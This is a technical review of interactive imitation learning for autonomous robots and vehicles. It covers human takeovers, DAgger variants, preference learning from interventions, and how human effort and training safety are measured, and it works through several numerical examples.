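# Reducing Human Intervention in Interactive Imitation and Preference Learning for Autonomous Systems

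## What is a human intervention, and why do learning machines need it?

In interactive imitation learning, a person supervises a robot, drone or self-driving car while it learns. The machine attempts the task using what it has learned so far. When the attempt goes wrong, the person takes the controls, brings the machine back to safety and hands back control. A training program then adjusts the machine's behaviour to fit what the person did. One unbroken stretch of human control is called a takeover, and each action the person performs during it that the program stores for training is called a correction.

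*Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes demonstrations, in which a person performs the whole task, from interventions, in which the person takes over only for the part that needs correcting. A simulated drone learned to land on a small platform, and it landed better when trained on demonstrations followed by interventions than on demonstrations alone, with 32% less data on average. However, interventions require somebody to watch the machine and react quickly, and they leave a half-trained machine in control for much of the time.

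The state is what the machine observes at one moment, the action is what it does next, and the policy is the learned rule it uses to choose an action based on the state. Most policies are probabilistic, so π(a|s) stands for the probability that policy π gives to action a in state s. For continuous actions, such as setting a steering angle, π(a|s) is a probability density. The expert, usually a person, supplies the corrections.

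### Why copying an expert goes wrong

The simplest way to teach a policy by example is behaviour cloning. An expert performs the task while a program records each state and the action the expert took in it. Supervised training then makes those actions likely under the policy π by minimising the average of −log π(a|s) over the records. In the late 1980s, Pomerleau's ALVINN system used behaviour cloning to learn to steer a vehicle along a highway from camera images.

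The recordings cover only the states that the expert visited. Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, encountered this problem when teaching a small drone to fly through a forest. Their pilot avoided trees early, so most of the recordings showed straight flight with trees off to the side. The learned controller was a little worse than the pilot, and eventually it flew straight at a trunk, closer than the pilot had ever been. The recordings contained no hard turn for it to copy. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses the general term "covariate shift" for a mismatch between the states in the training data and those the machine meets in use. Here the controller's own small errors cause the mismatch and then enlarge it.

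Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard measure of the damage, a theorem from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. Let the task last T steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the chance that the policy picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits. The total expected cost J of the cloned policy then satisfies

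J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + εT².

The bound contains the square of T because a first mistake can happen at any of T steps and, in the worst case, spoils every step after it, which is up to T steps again. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound allows an extra cost of 0.001 × 100² = 10, a tenth of the task's maximum cost. If mistakes did not lead to further mistakes, the figure would be 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. A real task may stay far below the bound, but Ross and colleagues also quote a sequence-prediction problem with an exact formula, which gives about 4.7 expected mistakes for the same ε and T.

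### DAgger

The remedy in the same paper is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The idea is to let the learner make its mistakes and to collect the expert's answers in the states that those mistakes lead to. It runs in rounds:

1. The expert performs the task, and a program trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. That policy runs in the world. In the general version a weighted coin toss gives the expert control at some steps, with a probability β that shrinks from round to round; in the simplest version the policy has control throughout.
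3. For every state along the way, the expert supplies the action that would have been right there.
4. The program adds these labelled states to everything it has collected so far and trains the next policy on the whole set.
5. After the last round, the researchers keep whichever policy did best in validation.

For the best policy of the series, Ross and colleagues prove a bound of the form

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε′ + O(1).

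The new quantity u is the most extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert acts at every later step. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant. With u = 1 and an error rate of 0.001, the main term is 1 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, a hundredth of the figure for cloning. When a wrong action cannot be corrected, such as driving a car over the edge of a mountain road, u can be as large as T, and the main term returns to 10.

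This comparison somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage. Its error rate ε′ is that of the best available policy on the states from all the rounds, including the awkward ones, and may be higher than 0.001. The O(1) term does not grow with T, but in a task of 100 steps it could easily exceed 0.1. Ross and colleagues also assume unlimited trajectories in each round and a strongly convex loss, which neural networks do not normally have. Their finite-sample version needs on the order of u²T² rounds, which is ten thousand here before any constant factors, while the forest drone had three rounds indoors. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) accordingly warn, in their robot learning survey *Physical AI*, against treating the bounds as a guarantee for a finite data set.

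*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) later showed that the squared growth depends partly on the loss that training minimises. If training uses the logarithmic loss given above, the expert is deterministic, one policy serves for all time steps, and the learner's class of policies contains the expert's, then the performance gap between the cloned policy and the expert also grows only in proportion to T. Under these conditions, DAgger cannot improve on cloning without further assumptions. In experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the cloned policies did not fall further behind the expert as the task got longer.

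A year later, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) objected in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that this argument requires the copy to match the expert more closely than any learner can when actions are continuous, such as steering angles and joint movements. They proved that the error of a smooth, deterministic copy in use can then exceed its training error by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task, even when the physical system damps disturbances by itself. Policies that commit to several actions at a time can avoid this growth in error, as can diffusion policies, which generate actions by removing random noise step by step, and plain cloning with sufficiently varied demonstrations.

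Measurements on trained policies fit neither extreme neatly. In *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), cloning got markedly worse as tasks got longer and DAgger less so, probably because the class of policies could not represent the expert. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) asked why robot-arm policies do better when they carry out several actions before observing again. The usual explanation is compounding error. On a simulated furniture-assembly task, however, measures to reduce compounding error, including takeover data, changed this advantage much less than switching to an expert whose actions depended only on the current state. Human experts' actions also depend on their memory of what they have just done. So compounding error is real and can be severe with continuous actions, but it is one of several causes of failure, and εT² poorly predicts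 any particular robot's performance.

### Labelling from the passenger seat

Under DAgger, a person has to steer a machine that does not follow their commands. The pilot of the forest drone moved a joystick whose commands the computer recorded but never sent to the aircraft. Without seeing the effect of a turn, the pilot tended to turn too hard, and the controller could learn the exaggeration. Reaction time added a delay, which got worse the faster the drone flew. Ross and colleagues drew a line on the video to show roughly where the current command would lead, and let the pilot label the recording afterwards at a third of its original speed. They also allowed the pilot to take over or force a landing before a crash, so the data left out the worst states, which strict DAgger would have required. With these changes, the pilot no longer needed to step in after three rounds indoors, and the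 drone avoided more than 680 trees over flights totaling more than 3 km.

In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016), ten participants trained a robot to push one object clear of a cluster, once by ordinary demonstration and once by labelling the robot's own attempts after the fact. With 60 trajectories, policies trained on demonstrations succeeded 60% of the time, and those trained on labels succeeded 40% of the time. The labels were often inconsistent. In a simulated grid world with a flawless artificial supervisor, labelling clearly outperformed demonstration when the policy was linear and matched it when the policy was more flexible, which suggests that the human labels were a large part of the problem. The human study was only a pilot, though, and today's policies are far larger.

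The coin toss in DAgger's second step also makes driving harder for a human. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues noted in *HG-DAgger* (2018) that if control jumps between person and policy from one step to the next, the vehicle responds to the wheel only some of the time. The driver experiences this as lag and overcorrects. Their more intuitive alternative, Human-Gated DAgger, lets the policy drive until the person judges that the car has entered an unsafe region. The person then takes sole control until the car is safe again and presses a button to hand it back. The program adds only the actions from these stretches to the training set, and after each round it retrains the policy on all the data collected so far.

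Kelly and colleagues tested the three approaches on a two-lane road with stationary cars about 30 metres apart. All three started from a policy cloned from 10,000 expert actions, followed by five rounds with about 2,000 more in each. In simulation, DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the policy had the larger share of control, and the researchers suspected the perceived lag was the cause. They then tested the approaches on a real car driving among simulated obstacles. Over the first 5,000 samples, the cloned policy collided once and left the road six times, DAgger collided once and left the road once, and HG-DAgger did neither. Kelly and colleagues caution that this is too little driving to support strong statistical conclusions. They say HG-DAgger's main limit is that it suits only tasks in which a person can recognise danger and react in time.

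The HG-DAgger algorithm is no longer current, but its procedure is still in daily use. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) groups it with methods that add takeovers to the data and retrain the whole policy offline, with the drawback that no improvement takes effect until the next round of training is complete. In *Pixel-UMI* (2026), an operator corrected a two-armed robot as it folded boxes and hung up jackets, in two rounds of 60 successful attempts per task.

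### Who decides when the person takes over

During such training neither the machine nor the person is fully in charge, and the actions that actually reach the motors come from a mixture of the two. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, write this mixed behaviour policy as

π_b(a|s) = π_n(a|s) · (1 − I(s,a)) + π_h(a|s) · G(s).

Here π_n is the policy of the machine (the novice) and π_h that of the human. I(s,a) equals 1 if the person would override action a in state s and 0 if not, and G(s) is the probability that the machine proposes an action the person would override. Suppose a car approaches a stopped lorry and its policy brakes with probability 0.7 and accelerates with probability 0.3. The person overrides acceleration and always brakes. Then G = 0.3, and the car brakes with probability 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. As the machine improves, G shrinks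 towards zero and the mixture approaches the machine's own policy. Takeovers therefore provide data from the situations that the machine's own actions lead to, while preventing most crashes.

In human-gated learning, the function I is the person's own judgment about when to intervene. People are good at this because they can see where a motion is heading and allow for how much the machine has learned. But they must watch the whole time, even when nothing happens for long stretches. In robot-gated learning, the machine decides when to call the person, who is free to do something else until then. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) sets out the difference formally. While the machine has control, its test can use only the state and its own proposed action, because the person's action is not yet known. Once the person has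 taken over, a second test can compare the two actions, and the machine takes control back when they are close enough.

The weak point of robot gating is the first test, which determines when the machine calls for help. If the machine fails to detect a problem, it won't call, and if it calls too readily, it takes up the human attention that robot gating is meant to save. Researchers have tried many rules for when to call, from disagreement among several copies of the policy to the estimates of task progress in *Reward-DAgger* (2026). Human gating needs no such rule, but a person has to watch the machine for hours.

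### What a takeover reveals about preference

HG-DAgger treats a takeover as a short new demonstration. But by taking over, the person also rejects the action the machine was about to perform, and training only on the correction discards that information.

Preference learning can use it. The raw material is the preference pair, two actions for the same state of which one, a⁺, carries the mark of the better and the other, a⁻, of the worse. Training minimises a logistic loss, averaged over all pairs:

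loss = −log σ(β log π(a⁺|s) − β log π(a⁻|s)).

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the positive constant β sets how strongly a difference between the two actions affects the loss. Suppose β = 1 and a policy gives the better action a probability of 0.2 and the worse one 0.6. The difference of the logarithms is log(0.2/0.6) ≈ −1.10, so σ gives 0.25 and the loss is −log 0.25 ≈ 1.39. If training reverses the two probabilities, σ gives 0.75 and the loss falls to about 0.29. Cai and colleagues use β = 0.1 in their preference method, so the same reversal lowers the loss only from 0.75 to 0.64.

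The loss depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a policy with probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01 has the same loss as one with 0.6 and 0.2, even though the first puts nearly all of its probability on actions that nobody has judged. Cai and colleagues therefore add an ordinary behaviour-cloning loss on the corrections, which keeps the policy close to what the expert did.

Researchers usually collect preferences by showing people pairs of recorded behaviours and asking which is better, but this takes a great many answers. A takeover during driving produces a preference pair without anyone having to answer a question. The program records the state s, the action a_n that the policy proposed and the action a_h that the person performed instead. It stores them as the triple (s, a⁺ = a_h, a⁻ = a_n), which marks the person's action as preferred to the policy's.

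The pair requires no extra work from the person, but it is an inference about what they thought. Cai and colleagues assume that the expert always knows the best correction and carries it out accurately, which they list as a limitation. A driver who grabs the wheel out of nerves when the car would have managed, or who brakes when swerving would have been wiser, produces a pair that looks like any other.

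### MetaDrive and the simulated expert

Researchers can't compare algorithms by putting hundreds of half-trained cars on public roads, so much of the evidence on takeovers in driving comes from *MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021), a simulator in which a person can take the controls at any time. It is designed to produce endlessly varied driving scenes. A generator joins elementary road blocks one at a time, discarding any that would cross the existing road, and then adds traffic and obstacles. Users can also import real maps from the Waymo and Argoverse collections. Li and colleagues gave up photorealism for speed and a proper physics engine for chassis and wheels, and the simulator can run at up to 300 frames a second on a standard PC. For safety research, it scatters broken-down vehicles and traffic cones on the road and penalises each collision.

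In the version Cai and colleagues use for their preference method, the car must reach a destination through heavy traffic. The state is a list of 259 numbers from the car's sensors, and the action is two numbers between −1 and 1, one for steering and one for acceleration. Ten steps make one second. Researchers train the policy on one set of scenes and test it without an expert on another, to guard against one that has only memorised its roads. The measurements are cleaner than a real car's, which are affected by glare and dirty lenses.

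Researchers often have a simulated expert, a policy trained beforehand, make the corrections instead of a person, because experiments with people are slow and vary a good deal from one trial to the next. Simulated experts date back to DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested on the game Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert. In *InfraVLA* (2026), a study of robot navigation, a path planner with full knowledge of the map took over whenever the simulated robot strayed from the demonstrated route. On a real robot, the operator would do this.

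Cai and colleagues trained their simulated experts for 20 million steps with a reinforcement-learning method that penalises safety violations. In MetaDrive, the expert takes over according to a fixed rule. A program forecasts the car's path for the next ten steps, and the expert drives for those steps if the forecast shows the car crashing or leaving the road, or if the car is too slow. In robot-arm tasks, the expert takes over when the forecast reward is too low.

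This simulated expert is useful for comparing methods because each method gets the same supervisor, which never tires and applies the same standard throughout. But it is an idealized model of a person, since it has no reaction time and misses nothing in its forecast. It has also practised for 20 million steps so that a learner can manage with about 10,000, which makes sense only in an experiment. The expert consults the forecast whichever method is being trained, so the older methods in these comparisons also get a supervisor that sees trouble a second ahead. Such experiments can show which method learns more from a given kind of takeover, but only experiments with people can show whether a preview of the machine's path makes a human supervisor's work easier.

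## How are human effort and training safety measured?

To tell whether a method makes a supervisor's work easier, researchers have to decide what counts as work. A supervisor steers the system, watches it, waits for its calls and drops other tasks to answer them. Most studies measure the steering, which the training program already records, and some measure nothing else.

### Steering and watching

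The simplest measure of human effort is the number of corrections used. It measures how much of the person's driving the learner needed, but not how long the person spent at the controls.

The intervention rate is the share of training steps in which a human operator steers. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports it for PACT, a method in which a robot arm learns by trial and error while an operator steps in. The rate averaged 32.3% over five tasks, compared with 47.1% for an earlier method, HIL-SERL, a relative fall of 31%. Average training time also fell, from 80.7 minutes with HIL-SERL to 63.0 with PACT. If steps are evenly paced, multiplying rate by time for each task gives an average of about 24 minutes of steering with PACT and 40 with HIL-SERL, a fall of 41%. But the operator has to watch throughout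 training, and the time spent watching fell by only 22%.

The rate also depends on which actions are counted in the total. *Easy-IIL* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) divides human actions by all actions in the final data set, including demonstrations recorded before interactive training starts. An assistant program that needs only one human demonstration supplies most of these. On two simulated tasks, people performed 4.6% and 2.8% of the actions in the initial demonstrations, compared with 100% under the best conventional method. Part of the reported nine- to tenfold overall reduction therefore comes from these demonstrations, which precede any takeover, so it can't be compared with PACT's figure.

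The intervention rate may fall while the operator works longer. In *Robot Learning on the Job*, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) tested Sirius, a system in which an operator oversees a robot arm at work and the resulting data improve its policy in rounds. The share of intervention steps fell from round to round, but each round lasted until the operator had supplied a fixed number of them, equal to a third of the initial demonstration data. If that number were 1,000, for example, a round would take 5,000 steps at an intervention rate of 20% and 10,000 steps at 10%. The operator would steer as much as before but supervise for twice as long. The robot would also get more work done in that time, which is the purpose of the system.

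In discussing limitations, Liu and colleagues call the percentage of intervention a "simplistic way of measuring human workload" and add that Sirius still requires constant monitoring. They also used only one operator per task. A cautious operator takes over earlier and more often than a relaxed one, so the intervention rate partly reflects how cautious the operator is.

Attended steps are those during which the expert must watch or steer. In a human-gated method, every training step is attended. In a robot-gated method, researchers usually count only the steps the expert steers, assuming the expert is free the rest of the time.

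### One session, two winners

The choice of measure can change which system appears to need less human effort. In a hypothetical comparison, two systems each train for 10,000 steps. System A is human-gated, so a person watches throughout and steers for 1,500 steps. System B is robot-gated and calls the person 100 times, for a total of 2,500 steps.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections used | 1,500 | 2,500 |
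| Intervention rate | 15% | 25% |
| Attended steps | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Steps on call | 0 | 7,500 |

A has the lower intervention rate, but B needs only 2,500 attended steps to A's 10,000. That count leaves out the time a person needs, each time B asks for help, to stop other work, look at the scene and work out what the robot was trying to do. If this takes the equivalent of c steps, B's 100 requests bring its total to 2,500 + 100c, which is below A's 10,000 only while c is under 75. At MetaDrive's ten steps a second, 75 steps is 7.5 seconds. Someone already at the controls could respond that quickly, but someone answering email in the next room probably couldn't.

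In this sum, a watched step counts as much as a steered one. If watching takes only a fraction v of the effort of steering, A's total drops to 1,500 + 8,500v, and once v is below about 12%, B takes more effort than A even if call-ins take none. B's other 7,500 steps count as zero, although a person on call can't leave the building or start anything that can't be interrupted. If each of those steps counts as a fifth of an attended one, B's total before call-ins rises from 2,500 to 4,000. For B to stay within A's original total of 10,000, each call-in can then add the equivalent of at most 60 attended steps.

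Cai and colleagues' MetaDrive results show a similar reversal for their robot-gated method, the Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM), which learns from earlier takeovers when to call the expert. They allowed every method 2,000 attended steps with a simulated expert, then tested the policies without the expert on new roads. Proxy Value Propagation (PVP) is an earlier human-gated method, and the last three rows list robot-gated methods.

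| Method | Corrections | All training steps | Intervention rate | Attended steps | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 0.9K | 2K | 45% | 2K | 61% |
| PVP | 0.4K | 2K | 19% | 2K | 62% |
| Ensemble-DAgger | 2K | 3.6K | 55% | 2K | 60% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 2K | 9.5K | 21% | 2K | 58% |
| AIM | 1.9K | 7.7K | 24% | 1.9K | 82% |

AIM needed nearly five times as many expert corrections as PVP, and its intervention rate was also higher. But the two methods required about the same number of attended steps, and AIM produced a much better policy. Ensemble-DAgger and ThriftyDAgger used the same number of corrections and finished with similar success. Ensemble-DAgger's intervention rate was 55% and ThriftyDAgger's was 21%, only because ThriftyDAgger's car drove more steps by itself. In a second test, a grid world in which the learner has to find its way through doors, AIM had a lower intervention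 rate than PVP (9% against 12%) but used twice as many corrections (0.4K against 0.2K).

Under AIM, the car drove about 5,800 steps while the expert was in effect on call, and none of these steps count as expert effort. At ten steps a second, PVP's supervisor would finish after three minutes and twenty seconds, while AIM's would have to stay available for nearly thirteen minutes. AIM also begins with one or two trajectories that the expert watches in full. This watching isn't counted either, because the stated rule counts only the expert's own steps for robot-gated methods. The expert here was a program, so nobody had to wait, and Cai and colleagues list the lack of experiments with people as a limitation.

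### The cost of switching

Counting takeovers shows how often the person has to act but not for how long, and counting corrections has the opposite fault. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, combine the two in a formula for the supervisor's burden:

B = L · C + D.

Here D is the expected number of actions the supervisor performs in an episode, and C is the expected number of context switches, which are changes of control in either direction. The latency L is the time one switch takes, in units of one action. A takeover includes two switches, one at each end. Ten takeovers of two actions each take 20L + 20 units of time, and two takeovers of ten actions each take 4L + 20. Both cases involve 20 corrections, but if L is 5, the burden is 120 in the first and 40 in the second. In these terms, System B's limit of 75 steps per call-in corresponds to a latency of 37.5.

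LazyDAgger asks for fewer but longer takeovers than SafeDAgger, the robot-gated method it builds on. Whether that pays depends on L. Setting the two burdens equal gives the cutoff latency

L* = (extra supervisor actions) / (switches saved),

above which LazyDAgger is cheaper. On three simulated walking and running robots, LazyDAgger cut the switches by 79%, 56% and 46%, and the cutoffs were 0.0, 4.3 and 7.6. In the first case it was cheaper at any latency. In the third, SafeDAgger asked for far fewer supervisor actions, but its policy didn't perform as well, so at low latencies the smaller burden also bought less.

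A cutoff of 7.6 actions is less than a second for a car that acts ten times a second, but more than a minute for a robot that takes ten seconds to move a piece of cloth. The supervisor in these simulations was a trained policy, so L had to be left as a free variable in the results. The formula has no term for watching or waiting. It also applies to a setting where the robot can pause until the supervisor is ready, which a car in traffic can't do.

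### Asking the person

Step counts do not measure how tiring each step is, so some researchers give participants a questionnaire, usually the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). Participants rate their mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The unweighted average of the six ratings is called the Raw TLX score.

In Zhang and colleagues' user study, ten people rated the workload of two simulated tasks, and five of them also rated two tasks on a real arm, on scales from 0 to 100. The average scores were 25.3, 33.4, 28.8 and 38.3 with the assistant program, and 56.5, 70.3, 62.5 and 81.7 with the conventional method that people found least taxing. The reported workload fell by a little over half, while the intervention rate fell by a factor of nine to ten. Questionnaire scores aren't quantities like minutes, so the two reductions shouldn't be expected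 to match exactly. But the participants still had to monitor the robot and catch its near-failures, which probably explains much of the difference.

The average also doesn't show which kind of strain has changed. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), people guided a swarm of robots either directly or through a helper robot that herded the others, and the helper lowered the average from 11.87 to 9.66 on a 21-point scale. The paper suggests that the helper may have mostly reduced mental demand and effort, since trials with and without it had the same time limits and a similar pace. Scales vary between studies, so a score of 25 in one paper can't be compared with a score of 10 in another.

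*ThriftyDAgger* (2021) shows why the separate ratings are useful, since the same average could reflect either of two different complaints. Participants supervised three robots under four methods while playing a memory game, then rated their mental demand and frustration from 1 to 5. They rated HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger worse than the other two methods, for opposite reasons. Under HG-DAgger, they found it cumbersome to keep track of all the robots at once. Under SafeDAgger, the robots asked for help so often, and in such similar situations, that participants could not make progress in the game.

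For that reason *EgoAsk* (2026), a study of how people teach household robots about their belongings, added nine questions to the usual six, covering the burden of monitoring for gaps, reconstructing the context and being interrupted. Answers to the three questions about context were not consistent enough to combine into one score, so the researchers analysed them separately. If getting back into a situation involves several difficulties, LazyDAgger's single latency L is also a rough approximation.

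A side task can measure how much effort watching takes without relying on opinion. *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026) measures how much longer people take to complete a task with a robot arm when they must also monitor something else. Suppose a job takes 60 seconds alone and 75 seconds while watching a robot. Watching then takes up 15 of every 75 seconds, or a fifth of the person's time. With v = 0.2, System A in the invented session requires effort equal to 3,200 steps instead of 10,000, and System B still requires less only if each call-in adds fewer than 7 steps. This assumes that the person can do other work while watching and still notice trouble in time, which is doubtful for a car.

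### Return on human effort

A robot that never asks for help requires no effort and may achieve nothing, so a measure of effort needs a measure of success beside it. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, put both into one number, the return on human effort. Their setting is a fleet of N robots that share M remote supervisors. With the average over runs left implicit, the definition is

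return = (M/N) × total reward / (1 + total human time).

In the experiments by Hoque and colleagues, the reward is 1 for each completed task. Human time is the total number of steps supervisors spend on robots, including time spent putting fallen robots back on their feet, measured in units of 100 steps. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero. If 10 supervisors spend a total of 20,000 steps helping 100 robots, and the fleet completes 500 tasks, the return is 0.1 × 500 / 201, or about 0.25. A fleet of the same size that completes only 50 tasks but gets no help has a return of 0.1 × 50 / 1 = 5, about twenty times as much. Apart from such extreme cases, the return is roughly proportional to tasks completed per unit of human time. It leaves out the burden of switching between robots, since Hoque and colleagues assume that supervisors switch without delay and understand every situation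 perfectly.

Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, adapted the measure to one robot by dividing the success rate of the human-machine team by 1 + H/T, where H is the number of human interventions and T the number of time steps. Zhang and colleagues' intervention rate keeps only the H/T from this formula, with H as the number of human actions. If Systems A and B from the invented session both succeed every time, counting H this way gives A a return of 1/1.15 = 0.87 and B one of 1/1.25 = 0.80. These figures leave out the effort of the person who watched A for 10,000 steps.

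In *Reward-DAgger*, whose robot calls for help when its estimated progress drops or stalls, the expert keeps control until the end of the episode. The researchers therefore count episodes instead of steps:

return = team success rate / (1 + share of episodes with a takeover).

The denominator now lies between 1 and 2, so human help can at most halve the score. A team that succeeds every time but needs a takeover in every episode scores 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, the same as a robot that works unaided and fails half the time, which scores 0.5/(1 + 0) = 0.5. The two may be about equally useful for stacking blocks, but few people would consider them equally useful for driving a car. A takeover in the last second of an episode also counts as much as one in the first.

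In one of the paper's results, a robot arm that had to take a towel and a screwdriver out of a basket succeeded in 90% of 20 unaided runs after two rounds of training, and its return on human effort was 0.769. With 20 runs, only 20 successes and 6 calls for help give that figure. At its unaided success rate, the robot would have scored 0.90 by never calling. If a robot succeeds with probability p on its own and the expert rescues every run that would otherwise fail, calling in a share h of episodes raises the score only while 1/(1 + h) is greater than p. For p = 0.9 the limit is 11%, or two calls in 20 runs, and those calls would have to come in exactly the two runs that were going to fail. The better the robot, the more each false alarm lowers its score, so the easiest way for a good robot to score high is not to call.

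The real-robot figures also depend on an annotator's judgement. When the robot called for help during an evaluation run, the annotator decided whether an expert could still have saved the situation. If so, the run counted as a success for the team, without an expert having to demonstrate the rescue.

Recent papers haven't settled on one measure. PACT reports intervention rates and running times, *Easy-IIL* reports intervention rates and questionnaire results, and *Reward-DAgger* reports return on human effort. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) hold effort constant by giving each method five episodes with corrections, then compare success rates. This avoids having to decide how much effort an hour of watching represents, but five episodes can contain very different amounts of steering. In their paper on preference learning, Cai and colleagues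 plot test success against the total number of training steps, which for a human-gated method is the number of steps a person watches.

### Counting crashes

Measuring safety requires two counts. Training safety cost is the number of unsafe events, such as collisions and leaving the road, while the machine is learning and the expert can still take over. Test safety cost is the number when the finished policy runs alone. The two can differ widely because training safety cost reflects the expert's performance as well as the policy's. An alert expert can prevent unsafe events throughout training even if the policy is very poor. When Cai and colleagues report a lower safety cost for AIM than for its rivals, they mean test safety cost, measured on test roads with no expert present.

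Training safety cost grows with the number of steps in a session. A car that crashes once per 1,000 steps will have about two crashes in a session of 2,000 steps and nearly eight in one of 7,700, although it is equally dangerous in both. Comparisons at equal attended steps, like the one in the AIM paper, give robot-gated methods much longer sessions, so the safety cost is of little use there unless it is divided by the session's total steps.

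*Fleet-DAgger* counts hard resets, in which a person must restart a robot that has fallen over, dropped its object or otherwise got stuck, and idle time, which robots spend waiting for that person. Both measures are needed because a robot waiting on the floor can't fall again, so leaving it there can lower the reset count without making training safer. The method proposed by Hoque and colleagues does leave fallen robots waiting at the start of training, because the supervisors' time is better spent teaching the others. It needed fewer resets than competing methods in most tests, but more when a robot hand had to turn a cube. The researchers suspect that prompt resets gave the hand more chances to drop the cube.

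Test safety cost has a similar weakness, since a car that never moves has no crashes. It therefore needs to appear alongside the success rate or the share of the route completed, both of which the AIM paper reports. Neither safety count distinguishes scraping a traffic cone from a head-on collision unless the researchers weight the events, and neither includes near misses.

To detect danger before it leads to crashes, Cai and colleagues also track the deviation ratio, which is how often the learner's action differs markedly from the expert's at moments when the expert would brake suddenly or turn sharply. This gives many more data points than crashes do. But it requires an expert to say what they would do at every step, even when the machine is driving, which would tire a human expert but not a simulated one.

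Crashes are rare, so a small number of test episodes gives an unreliable estimate of the crash rate. Each AIM policy drove 50 test episodes. A policy that completes 50 independent episodes without a crash could still have a true crash rate of almost 6% per episode, because a policy with that rate has about a 5% chance of completing all 50 without crashing (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). Lowering this upper limit to 1% takes about 300 crash-free episodes, which can be run quickly in a simulator but would take weeks of driving on a real road.

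## How do learners get more out of each correction?

HG-DAgger imitates only the person's actions during a takeover. It discards the steps that the machine drove without objection and the action that caused the person to step in. Later methods use more of this information, but the person still has to watch throughout and decide when to take over.

### Weighting corrections more heavily

Once a robot works fairly well, it controls most steps itself, so the few corrections have little influence on training. Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), which Mandlekar and colleagues introduced in 2020, gives corrections a larger weight than other data. For Sirius, the system that learns while the robot is at work, Liu and colleagues divided the data more finely. They separate demonstrations, corrections, the 15 steps before each takeover, and the rest of the robot's own steps. They then choose the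 share P* that each class should have in training and weight each step by

w = P*(class) / P(class),

where P is the share that the class actually has. Corrections count for half of the total, the steps before a takeover for nothing, and demonstrations for their actual share. The robot's other steps make up the remainder.

Suppose a data set has 10,000 steps, of which 2,000 are demonstrations, 1,000 are corrections, 500 come just before takeovers and 6,500 are other robot steps. Each correction then has a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, each demonstration step a weight of 1, and each ordinary robot step a weight of 0.3/0.65 ≈ 0.46. IWR treats everything except corrections as one class. If corrections had the same half share, IWR would give every other step a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, including both demonstration steps and those just before takeovers.

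After three rounds, Sirius had success rates 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on a real arm than the best earlier methods, although the real-arm figures come from one training run per method. Giving corrections half of the total weight worked better than giving them more or less. Much of the useful information seems to lie in the attempts that people interrupt. On a simulated assembly task, a policy trained on only 500 of more than 3,000 attempts did at least as well as one trained on all of them, when those with the fewest takeovers were discarded first.

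A weight of zero removes a rejected action from the data, but it does not train the policy to avoid it. Weighted copying also treats each step separately, so a correction has no effect on the steps that lead up to it.

### Proxy Value Propagation

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The value Q(s,a) estimates the total reward that will follow if the machine takes action a in state s, with each reward multiplied by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay. Temporal-difference learning connects each step with the next by adjusting these estimates until the value of an action equals its immediate reward plus γ times the best value available in the next state.

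Normally somebody has to write the reward, and it is hard to put everything a passenger cares about into a formula. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, replaced it with labels taken from takeovers. In Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), a program stores the person's action a_h and the overridden action a_n for every step of a takeover. A second memory holds the steps that the machine drove by itself. Training minimises

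loss = average over takeover steps of [(Q(s,a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s,a_n) + 1)²]
  + average over all steps of [Q(s,a) − γ max Q(s′,a′)]².

The first average moves the value of the person's action towards +1 and that of the overridden action towards −1. The second applies temporal-difference learning without a reward, where s′ is the next state and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in it. The policy then learns to choose the action with the highest value.

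A small example with three states shows how the labels spread. In state 1 a car stands at a junction. Driving on takes it to state 2, an open stretch of road, while standing still leaves it in state 1. Driving on from state 2 takes it to state 3, just behind a stopped lorry. There the policy proposes to accelerate, and the person takes over and brakes. The labels give Q(3, brake) = 1 and Q(3, accelerate) = −1. Nobody has labelled anything in states 1 and 2. If γ is 0.9 and the network fits the labels exactly, the other values settle at

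Q(2, drive) = 0.9 × max(1, −1) = 0.9
Q(1, drive) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81
Q(1, stand) = 0.9 × 0.81 ≈ 0.73.

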